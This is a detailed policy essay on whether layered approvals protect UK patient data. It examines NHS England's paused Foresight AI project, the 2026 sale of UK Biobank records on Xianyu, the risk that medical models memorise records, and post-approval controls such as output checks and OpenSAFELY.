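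Some of the data came from GPs' records, which NHS England had collected during the pandemic for COVID-19 purposes only. The project therefore had to be COVID-19 research. Its official title mentions the pandemic, and the team planned to test predictions of about 1,500 diseases in the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection and over all of 2023. But only one of the three aims on the slides refers to COVID-19. The other two are to show that the NHS can train AI on national data and to stimulate debate about how it should use its data for all patients.

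Restricting use to a single purpose doesn't fit this kind of model well. The researchers could promise to use it only for questions about COVID-19, but the training that lets it predict strokes after an infection probably also lets it predict strokes in people who were never infected.

### One agreement for 71 projects

The umbrella approval was a data sharing agreement between the health service and a research consortium led by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). The agreement names 16 universities as data controllers.

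In its minutes for 12 June, NHS England's Advisory Group for Data (2025) lists 21 earlier meetings at which advisory bodies discussed this agreement. The group's predecessor, the Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data, held 18 of them. The Professional Advisory Group, through which GPs' representatives advise on the use of GP records, held two, and the Advisory Group for Data held one.

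Twenty of the 21 meetings took place before the end of 2022. Foresight began in 2023, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the data protection regulator by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential. At the only later meeting, in February 2024, NHS England told the advisers about an amendment it had already decided to approve. None of the 21 meetings was about the AI model, so any reassurance people took from them was false. In *Medical Records* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Merron confirmed that neither the Advisory Group for Data nor its predecessor had reviewed individual projects.

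The consortium's own oversight board did that job. Under the consortium's rules, which medConfidential quotes, a team sent the board a proposal, which it could approve, approve with conditions or refuse. A decision took a month on average. NHS England had a representative on the board, and a project needed this person's approval as well as the board's, according to another written answer, *NHS* (Merron, 2025). NHS England could therefore have refused Foresight before the training started.

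The consortium also had to send NHS England a list of its projects every quarter. The April 2025 list had 71 entries, including Foresight.

### The announcement and the pause

The universities announced the project on 7 May 2025. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) described "rigorous approval processes" and quoted a member of the public who had helped review and approve the project. Two cabinet ministers praised it.

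On 15 May, after the team had started training the model, the Advisory Group for Data received an update on the project. NHS England told the group that this use of data was novel, that other researchers might want to do something similar, and that staff were working on the data used and on the governance of such projects.

On 29 May, the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) emailed NHS England to ask it to pause the project, which it did the same day. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the BMA said that GPs had not known that anyone was training an AI model on data collected for COVID-19 research. The committee also asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office.

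Both organisations had members on the Professional Advisory Group, which discussed the umbrella agreement in 2020 and 2021. So GPs' representatives had advised on the programme but had no part in the later decision about the AI model.

### Eight more projects

By 5 June, NHS England had told the consortium not to start any new projects under the agreement. A week later, it took the last eight projects still waiting to the Advisory Group for Data. Six members attended, three of them independent of NHS England, although some missed part of the discussion. For each project, the main question was whether it was really about COVID-19.

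| Project | Group's view | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and cancer screening in people with severe mental illness | Supported | In scope, though COVID-19 could look like a secondary aim |
| Emergency visits for dental problems | Majority opposed, two in favour | COVID-19 not central enough, but changes might fix this |
| Care for an irregular heartbeat before and after the pandemic | Supported | In scope, and could inform national policy |
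| Stroke and dementia | Supported | In scope, but its prediction models should focus on COVID-19 |
| Prescriptions for stroke survivors | Majority opposed, two in favour on a condition | COVID-19 not central enough |
| Simulation of disease of the aorta | Majority opposed, two in favour | COVID-19 added to a wider project |
| Heart attack care for people with kidney disease and frailty | Supported | In scope, if the team removed references to future research |
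| Unplanned hospital use in the last year of life | Majority opposed, one unsure | Purpose too broad |

The group supported four projects, and a majority opposed the other four. medConfidential told the regulator that most of the projects were "not supported", which overstates the result.

It also said that the consortium had already approved all eight, and concluded that the consortium's standards were lower than NHS England's. But according to the Advisory Group for Data's minutes for 5 June, the eight were "already in review" by the consortium, and none appears on the list of projects from April. The consortium's board might have refused some of the four that the group opposed, or asked for changes. Without its decisions, nobody can compare the two bodies' standards on these projects.

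The national advisers at the meeting had a selection of papers from NHS England, which did not make clear which datasets the researchers would use in any of the eight projects. The advisers also had to ask whether any of the projects involved AI. Researchers on several projects planned to develop models, so the advisers told the data controllers that they should find out what would happen to those models after the projects ended.

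### What each layer could see and stop

The table compares the layers that might have prevented or limited Foresight.

| Layer | What it had to decide | What it saw of Foresight before training | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| National advisory groups | What to advise on the umbrella agreement | Nothing, as far as public minutes show | Nothing directly, because NHS England made the decisions |
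| Consortium's oversight board | Whether each project could go ahead | The team's proposal | The project |
| NHS England's representative on that board | Whether to approve each project | The team's proposal | The project, even if the rest of the board wanted it |
| NHS England's checks on what leaves the secure data environment | Whether results could leave | Nothing, because there were no results yet | The release of results, but not the training |
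| GPs' joint IT committee | Nothing | Nothing, according to its members | Nothing formally, although its objection led to the pause |

The role of the 16 universities is less clear. Merron said that the agreement allowed its data controllers to approve access for individual projects if the oversight board agreed, but did not say how they did so. medConfidential argues that the universities had little real choice but to rely on HDR UK, and that HDR UK and NHS England made the decisions that mattered.

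### Did anyone break the rules?

The government and medConfidential disagree partly because they judge the project against different promises. Merron described project approval by the oversight board as "part of the agreed process", which would mean the researchers did what the agreement required. medConfidential relies on what NHS England had told the public. NHS England said on its website that the Professional Advisory Group also reviewed applications involving GP data, and in its register of data uses that the agreement allowed no sub-licensing. A patient who read those pages would not have expected a consortium to approve an AI project by itself.

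Both accounts could be true. If so, the fault is mainly in the umbrella agreement and in how NHS England described its safeguards, and less in how the researchers behaved. It would still be serious, because GPs and patients had to rely on the public description.

NHS England's defence is strongest on security. It says that only approved researchers could use the data, that the data and the model have stayed in its secure data environment, and that nothing leaves without a check. The researchers also give a good reason for using everyone's records, since smaller datasets often lack people with rare diseases and people from minority groups. They acknowledged the COVID-19 limit, but medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* says that the original publicity barely mentioned it and that the organisations quickly edited their pages after the outcry. The King's announcement now states the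 limit plainly but still carries its original date of 7 May.

One minister called the data "anonymised", but medConfidential points out that they were only pseudonymised. For example, the dates a woman gave birth to her three children are almost certainly unique to her, so someone who knew them could find the rest of her history, although the secure environment makes this much harder.

The COVID-19 limit also mattered for patients who had used the national opt-out to refuse the use of their records for research and planning. NHS England did not apply the opt-out to pandemic research, which medConfidential accepts was legitimate in the pandemic. But if Foresight was really a general AI project, these patients' records may have been used for something they had refused.

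### What has happened since

NHS England asked its own data protection officer to review the data sharing. medConfidential complained that the review addressed the narrowest possible question, and that NHS England was investigating decisions it already considered appropriate. The Advisory Group for Data heard a spoken update in a confidential session on 7 August 2025, but its minutes don't record what was said. A year later, medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) noted that the report did not seem to be public.

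The regulator has been involved, but no finding from it appears to be public either. In September 2025, the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, according to *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests. medConfidential says that HDR UK told the regulator it had made no decisions about access to the data, and that the researchers' paper contradicts this.

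medConfidential reports that that paper, a preprint from August 2026, describes training on 55 million patients' records but contains no results from the model, because the team had not asked NHS England to check any for release before the pause. medConfidential therefore asks what the 2025 claims of success were based on. The researchers may have seen good results inside the secure environment, and much of the announcement was about what the model might do one day, but nobody outside can check how well it works.

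medConfidential also criticises the preprint for stressing ethnic diversity while leaving the health service's best ethnicity dataset off its list of sources. It suspects that the team either cut corners or failed to disclose everything it used. The team may simply have taken ethnicity from one of its other datasets, so this is weak evidence of anything improper.

The project had been on hold for more than 14 months when medConfidential wrote about the preprint. HDR UK nevertheless counts the work among the foundations of its AI strategy.

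Meanwhile, the government has changed the rules on the GP data. *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, by NHS England's director of privacy (Gray, 2026), explains a direction that took effect on 10 February. It requires NHS England to give approved studies the GP records it collected for COVID-19 purposes, for use in other health research. This covers only the records of participants who explicitly consented, or who lack the capacity to consent but can be included under the Mental Capacity Act. UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England were the first to seek approval.

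This time, NHS England made many more checks before sharing any data. It audited how the three studies obtain consent, and the Advisory Group for Data reviewed the consent forms. Another group, with members from the BMA and the RCGP, then examined the results. Each study needs approval from NHS England and the health department, and must sign a data sharing agreement.

medConfidential sees the direction as the formal end of the promise to use the data only for COVID-19. That is true for people who joined these studies, but the direction would not have permitted Foresight, since most of the 57 million people never gave explicit consent to a study. It could still repeat one feature of the case. NHS England approves a study, and the study then makes the data available to outside researchers in a secure data environment. Unless the detailed rules require more, a later project to train an AI model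 on these records might again need only the approval of the organisation that runs the umbrella.

### Too few layers, too many, or none for the model

Supporters of layered review can argue that Foresight had too few layers. A single board made the decision, and it belonged to the consortium whose research depended on the data. When a more independent group reviewed eight projects under the same agreement, a majority of its members opposed four of them.

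It is uncertain whether that group would have opposed Foresight. The group objected to the simulation of aortic disease because COVID-19 was an addition to a wider project, which also fairly describes Foresight's aims. But it supported the stroke and dementia study, which also planned to improve prediction models. The Foresight team could probably have met an objection about scope by rewriting its proposal, as the group suggested to the dental project's team, and might then have trained exactly the same model.

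The long delay came after approval, because NHS England had not settled with GPs whether anyone could train this kind of model on their records. Approval itself usually took the board about a month. People who think the layers do more harm than good can point out that advisory bodies spent 21 meetings on the agreement, and that a committee with no formal role still halted the project. More than a year later, no leak is publicly known, and hospitals have gained nothing from the model. An early refusal would have wasted less of the researchers' effort than a pause after they had finished the work.

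The evidence best supports the view that no layer outside the consortium had to consider the AI model itself. The national groups had considered a programme of COVID-19 research, mostly before the project existed. NHS England was still working on governance for such projects after the announcement. The advisers asked what happens to models afterwards in June 2025, when it was too late to affect how the team trained Foresight.

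This reading is also uncertain, because the oversight board may have discussed all these matters and its discussion of Foresight doesn't appear to be public. NHS England's representative, acting alone, could have refused the project, whereas the theory of responsibility diffusion might suggest that the arrangement left everyone powerless. The arrangement seems to have lacked a rule for when a proposal was too unlike the original programme for that person to approve without going back to the national advisers. Such a rule would have added a review for Foresight, but perhaps for few of the other 70 projects.

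One case can't show how often umbrella approvals go wrong. Foresight attracted attention because its researchers publicised it, and no published review covers the other projects on the April list. Several of their titles, including one on regional inequalities in heart disease, don't mention COVID-19, but a title is poor evidence of what a project does. The four objections among eight projects don't give a reliable rate. Even if the eight were a random sample, the share the advisers would oppose could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The eight were also the last projects in a programme that began in 2020, when a connection with COVID-19 was much easier to find.

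## Do approvals before training prevent the harms that come after it?

A committee that approves a project before it starts judges a plan. In the five-hospital project, the committee may learn from the plan that the team wants more data than it needs or has no legal basis for reading letters with names in them. It won't learn that a researcher will later lend a colleague a password, or that the finished model will repeat a sentence from one of the letters. The committee can attach conditions about passwords and testing, but somebody then has to check whether the team follows them.

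### UK Biobank records on a shopping site

UK Biobank is a charity that holds genetic, lifestyle and health data on 500,000 volunteers. They joined between 2006 and 2010 and agreed that researchers anywhere in the world could use their data for health research in the public interest. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous emailer, apparently a researcher in China, warned the charity that someone was offering participants' records for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba.

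An Oversight Committee set up by the charity's board investigated, and UK Biobank (2026) published its report in June. Staff had found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer records of individuals, and one of these described data on all 500,000 participants. The records contained no names, addresses or NHS numbers. According to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, the technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the records could reveal a participant's gender, month of birth, lifestyle, socioeconomic position and results from biological samples.

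The charity traced each of the three listings to an approved project at a Chinese hospital. Before approving a project, the charity checks the institution's record of health research and whether its country is under sanctions, and runs background checks on individual researchers. Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford, reviews applications, and the charity's Access Committee can refer difficult ones to its ethics advisers or a panel of participants. The institution then signs a contract that forbids it to pass the data on. Projects don't need their own approval from a research ethics committee, because an umbrella approval covers them all.

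In two of the three cases, the hospital's lead researcher said that someone outside the approved team had used a registered colleague's account. One was a postgraduate and the other a temporary employee. The third case is still unexplained. A screenshot in the listing came from one approved project, but the dataset that the project's lead researcher obtained from the seller had gone to a different project.

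The charity believes that all the sellers took the records out in much the same way. Since August 2024, its online research platform had marked the original data files so that nobody could download them, but researchers could still download their own results. Someone could alter a table of individual records, save it as a result and download it, and nobody checked result files before they were downloaded. The company that runs the platform looks for suspicious downloads only after they happen.

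The charity thinks nobody bought data through these listings. Its committee warns that this account relies heavily on what the hospitals said and that there was little chance to verify it. At least one seller had real records, since a firm working for the charity obtained an extract.

Another ethics or data access committee would probably not have prevented this, because two of the people involved were not named on any application and so could not have been vetted. A stricter rule about institutions might have worked. The *BMJ* editorial *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that intelligence officials raised concerns in 2025, after one in five successful applications came from China. Refusing every Chinese hospital would probably have prevented these three listings, but it would also have excluded many honest scientists and broken the charity's policy of treating researchers alike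 wherever they work.

Such a rule would not have stopped the charity's other leaks either. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes a March 2026 *Guardian* investigation, which found that researchers had exposed participants' data online dozens of times. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers had uploaded data along with it. In a statement about these uploads, UK Biobank said it had suspended a major American university over one careless researcher.

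### What the charity changed

The charity banned the hospitals and, at the government's request, closed the platform to everyone on 23 April. It told 28,582 researchers to expect the platform back in early May. The committee then made nine recommendations, all accepted by the board, including a check on every file that leaves the platform, audits of whether researchers have deleted old downloads, a dedicated security team and a full review of how the charity grants access. UK Biobank also says on its website that researchers will get no newly linked health records, such as GP data, until the new safeguards are in place.

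In *UKB-RAP*, the charity's chief executive, Collins (2026), announced that the platform would reopen in phases from September. At first, researchers could not download any results. Staff would later check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* sets further conditions. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied, and each institution had to show that it had completed its training, reports and deletions.

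The platform had not reopened by the end of September. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security company had found it secure, but Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported three weeks later that the charity was still waiting for the government and the health data bodies. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to hear about a staged reopening on 16 December.

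The charity responded to a failure after approval partly by adding several more approvals. When the hospitals first applied, the reviewers had to rely mostly on promises. With the added approvals, a security company can test a working platform, and the charity can check whether an institution deleted the last dataset it received before giving it another.

### Critics and defenders

Privacy campaigners at medConfidential had pointed out the gap in March 2026, before anyone reported the listings. Their *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) observed that the charity claimed to run a secure environment "seemingly without output checking", and that nobody independent had assessed it. After the listings appeared, their *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) accused the charity of telling its funders and others that the environment was secure.

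It also objects to the word "de-identified" because, as with the Foresight data, somebody who already knows a few facts about a person may be able to find the rest of that person's record. The *Guardian* tested this by matching some health details supplied by a volunteer with UK Biobank data. The charity replies that the volunteer cooperated. In a message to participants that March, Collins wrote that in 14 years there had been "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". This is somewhat reassuring, but a person who looked up a neighbour's diagnosis would be unlikely to report it.

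The government treated the affair as misconduct by the researchers. Murray called it "an unacceptable abuse of the UK Biobank charity's data" in the debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026). In July the Department of Health and Social Care issued *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance on how data holders should give approved users access.

Others worry more about overreaction. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre praised the charity for not treating every researcher as a risk, saying that doing so "would throttle the science the resource enables". The closure had already disrupted a lot of research. Researchers told the charity about missed thesis deadlines, interrupted analyses and expiring grants, and Collins extended all projects by six months.

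Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that reviewing projects before access and then trusting the researchers is not enough. Inoue wants to keep that review, but also to continue oversight for as long as anyone holds the data and make someone accountable for what happens to the data later. The article is based on one incident, so it explains how such oversight would help but doesn't measure how much.

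The Oversight Committee wasn't fully independent. Three of its five members were trustees, including the chairs of the committees on access and ethics, so people who had run the approvals helped judge why they had failed. The committee still concluded that the charity had been too slow to police what researchers did with the data.

### How often approved users break the rules

UK Biobank provides a rough lower figure for careless leaks. It has sent at least 80 legal notices asking GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to take down participants' data. Between 2012 and 2024, it let more than 4,000 projects download records. If each notice concerned a different project, about 2% of projects leaked data this way. The figure for known cases may be lower, because several notices can concern the same project.

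American figures on genetic data are lower. The NIH runs dbGaP, a repository that gives approved researchers access to genetic studies. Paltoo and colleagues reported in 2014 that 2,221 investigators had received data and that the agency knew of 27 policy violations, about one for every 82 investigators. The count is old, and it covers lapses such as using data for an unapproved purpose, which may not have exposed anyone.

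Audits tend to find more breaches than self-reporting does. NHS Digital, now part of NHS England, used to visit organisations that had received patient data and check whether they had kept to their agreements. A 2022 *BMJ* investigation was headlined "Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished". Those breaches ranged from serious failures to poor paperwork, and auditors don't pick organisations at random, so the total doesn't show how common breaches are among all approved users.

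All these counts probably miss many cases. UK Biobank already paid a company to search the internet for its data, but according to the independent expert who advised its committee, none of its controls had alerted it to the Xianyu listings. It learned of them because a stranger wrote to it. Use of a borrowed login also looks ordinary, because it is recorded under an approved researcher's name. UK Biobank is now searching its download logs, which go back to mid-2024 but may be incomplete.

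Data on researchers' own computers are even harder to track. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they deleted their copies when their contracts ended, though many may have deleted the data and ignored the reminder. The charity has the right to audit institutions but had relied largely on annual reports, in which they declare their own compliance. An institution can't report a breach it doesn't know about.

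Better monitoring therefore makes a data holder look worse at first. In a hypothetical case where researchers leak data from 8% of projects, a holder that notices a quarter of the leaks would record leaks in 2% of projects. If it doubled its detection rate, it would record 4%, even though leaks had not become more common. The same effect could easily mislead someone who compares a strict data holder with a lax one.

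### How a model can carry records out

A trained model is a large file of numbers that a research team will often want to export. Although the file contains no table of patients, exporting it can also export some of their data. Training adjusts the numbers to make the training data more likely, and a model can learn an unusual record so well that it reproduces parts of it when given the beginning.

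UK Biobank's committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. It asked for a faster review of this risk but reported no tests of its own.

Measurements on medical models suggest that the risk is real and varies widely. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested language models trained on medical text, including some trained on more than 13,000 inpatient records from an American health system. They found memorised text after every kind of training they examined. Up to 87% of what a model had memorised in an earlier round of medical training survived further training on a new task, so a team can't assume that later training will remove it.

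Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, studied models trained on coded medical records, which are closer to what most hospitals would supply. They gave the models varying amounts of information about a patient and found that the models leaked more when the attacker already knew more. They also separated memorisation from good guessing, since a model that predicts insulin for a patient with diabetes hasn't revealed anything private. If an attacker needs the dates and values of a dozen blood tests to learn one more fact, the practical danger is small. Patients with rare conditions are more exposed, because fewer details are enough to single them out.

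Ordinary checks on exports don't work well for models. Staff can check a table of averages for rows that describe only two people, but they can't find the patients in a model of Foresight's size, with 243 million parameters, by reading it. Checking file size doesn't help much either, because a limit that blocks the model could still let a stolen table through. At two bytes per parameter, such a model takes up about 486 megabytes, while a table with 20 five-character entries for each of 500,000 people takes up about 50.

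Some tests work better, but the team has to plan them before training. It can add invented records to the training data and later check whether the model completes them. The team can also train with differential privacy, which limits how much each person's record can affect the result. In its basic form, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number chosen in advance. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, which is strong protection. With ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which guarantees very little, though actual leakage may be much lower than that limit. A smaller ε requires more random noise during training, which tends to make the model less accurate, especially for small groups of patients.

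A committee can refuse to let training begin until the team has said which tests it will run for memorised records and what result would keep the model inside the secure data environment. The committee can't know that result before training. Few ethics committees could judge the right value of ε in differential privacy, so they would need advice from someone who can.

The NIH has chosen a blunter rule. In its March 2025 notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, it told approved users not to share generative models trained on controlled-access genomic data, or the models' parameters, with people outside the approved project. In effect, the restrictions on the data also apply to the model. This avoids the need to test models for leaks, but it also blocks models that would have passed, including ones that could have helped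 hospitals outside the project. The rule also depends on researchers following it, unless the data are kept in an environment that prevents them from exporting the model file.

### More approvals or better controls afterwards?

The table compares a further approval with five later controls, using the UK Biobank case.

| Control | What it might have done at UK Biobank | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
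| Another committee before access | Little, since two of those responsible were on no application | Anyone who gets access later |
| Stronger login checks | Made it harder to use a colleague's account | A colleague who helps willingly |
| Checks on files before they leave | Stopped most altered tables | Photographs of a screen, and records memorised by a model |
| Public log of what users run | Made odd activity easier to spot | Activity that nobody reads about, or that looks normal |
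| Audits of institutions | Found copies that nobody had deleted | Copies that someone has hidden |
| Power to halt | Prevented further exports | Records that have already gone |

Whether a second approval layer or a check on outputs would catch more harm depends on when the harm arises. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 projects would do harm, and that a charity has one approval layer, which catches 60% of the harmful projects whose defects are visible in the application. It can add a second layer that is equally effective, or an output check that catches 60% of the harms that arise after approval. If half of the harmful projects have visible defects, the first layer misses 4 of those 10. A second layer would catch 2.4 of the 4 on average, and an output check would catch 6 of the other 10. The second layer would catch more only if fewer than about 29% of harms arise after approval. The detection rates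 are invented, and an output check by reviewers who know nothing about AI models might catch far fewer than 60% of the harms the models cause.

Output checks also cost money. UK Biobank estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. If each cost £50,000 a year, the total would be £4 million, or about £140 for each researcher on its mailing list. The total is large for a charity, but the cost per researcher is small, and much less than some teams in Australia spent on a single hospital's approval. An automated checker would be cheaper to run, but it will make mistakes of its own, and someone who learns what it detects can disguise a file.

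#### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY goes further by keeping researchers away from the records altogether. A team at the University of Oxford built it in 2020 with partners including the companies that run GPs' record systems, and it covers about 58 million people in England. Researchers write their code on made-up data. The system runs that code on the real records where they are already stored, and trained staff check the resulting tables and charts before releasing them. A public website shows who ran which code and when. Projects still need NHS England's approval as well.

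With a borrowed OpenSAFELY login, the postgraduate in the UK Biobank case could have run an analysis but not opened the table of participants. The log would have shown the run under a colleague's name, though perhaps nobody would have looked. OpenSAFELY suits statistical studies better than AI training, because a team that builds a model usually wants to inspect records when something goes wrong, needs a lot of computing power, and produces a file that a checker can't read. If the university team asked to take its readmission model away, OpenSAFELY's staff would find it as hard to check as anyone else would.

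#### All of Us

All of Us, a large American health study funded by the NIH, has moved most of its scrutiny from projects to researchers. After their institution signs an agreement, researchers prove their identity, take a course and accept a code of conduct. They can then start projects in the study's secure environment without committee approval for each one. The median time from a researcher's registration to access was 29 hours, according to a 2024 paper in *Nature* on the study's genomic data.

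The researcher must describe each project in a public directory. Anyone who thinks a project may stigmatise a group of participants can ask the All of Us Resource Access Board to examine it. This is far less work for reviewers than approving every project in advance, but the board may never hear about a harmful project that has a dull description. The scheme also assumes that the person using the data is the one who took the course, an assumption that failed at two of the Chinese hospitals. UK Biobank warned All of Us that some of the Xianyu listings mentioned it. Most of those listings offered only advice or public statistics, so they aren't evidence that All of Us records leaked.

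#### When someone has to stop a project

A power to halt does little good if nobody can use it in time. UK Biobank's staff opened an incident within an hour of the email, but the full board heard about it a week later. UK Biobank closed the platform nine days after the warning. Its new rules call for telling a standing committee of the board within 24 hours.

The closure was also very crude. It stopped tens of thousands of people because of a few, and lasted for more than six months. An organisation that can suspend one project, or one kind of export, has less reason to hesitate. Nor could the closure reach the copies on researchers' own computers, which about 1,200 older projects were still allowed to keep in April 2026. Copies of models create the same problem. If the five hospitals keep the readmission model on their own systems, they can switch it off after discovering a leak, but if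 they have published the file, they can only ask people to delete it.

### Do approvals make people less watchful?

Critics suspect that approvals falsely reassure people, who then stop looking for problems once a project has passed. Power made a similar argument about audits. Direct evidence is limited. No controlled study seems to have compared how carefully researchers or institutions protect data with and without an extra approval, and UK Biobank's experience can be interpreted in more than one way.

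The charity's use of the Five Safes, a widely used framework for keeping data, projects, people, settings and outputs safe, fits the suspicion well. Under "safe outputs", the charity listed its review of researchers' publications. Reading a paper won't reveal that someone has taken a table of half a million records, so the charity could regard all five as covered while nobody checked the files that left the platform. Funders who saw the list might reasonably have thought the data was safer than it was.

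But the charity's leaders knew about the gap. They had ranked the loss or exposure of data as their highest strategic risk, obtained a grant for an automated output checker, and agreed with NHS England in 2025 that GP records would stay off the platform until output checks existed. They seem to have knowingly accepted the risk for the other data because checking by hand was expensive and the automated system wasn't ready. False assurance is a less likely explanation, given the precautions they took.

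The researchers who lent their logins, if they did so knowingly, may have thought it was harmless to let a colleague in because the project had been approved. They may also have been busy, or have shared passwords as people do in offices without an ethics committee. Nothing published about the case shows which explanation is correct.

Evidence about the public is a little better but doesn't settle the question. In the European experiments, a review made people more willing to share their data. Relying on a review is a problem only if it does less than people think, and the experiments didn't measure what participants thought a committee would check. After the listings, UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 participants. By 22 May, 158 of them (about one in 2,700) had confirmed that they were withdrawing, and another 109 were undecided. The rest may still have had good reasons to trust the charity,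 or many of them may never have read the letter.

A data holder could test fairly cheaply whether approvals make people less careful. It could send half of its newly approved teams the usual letter, and the other half a letter that also lists what no reviewer has checked, such as who will use each login and whether a trained model retains records. If approvals do make people less careful, the teams with the longer letter should report more problems, share fewer accounts and delete their data more promptly.
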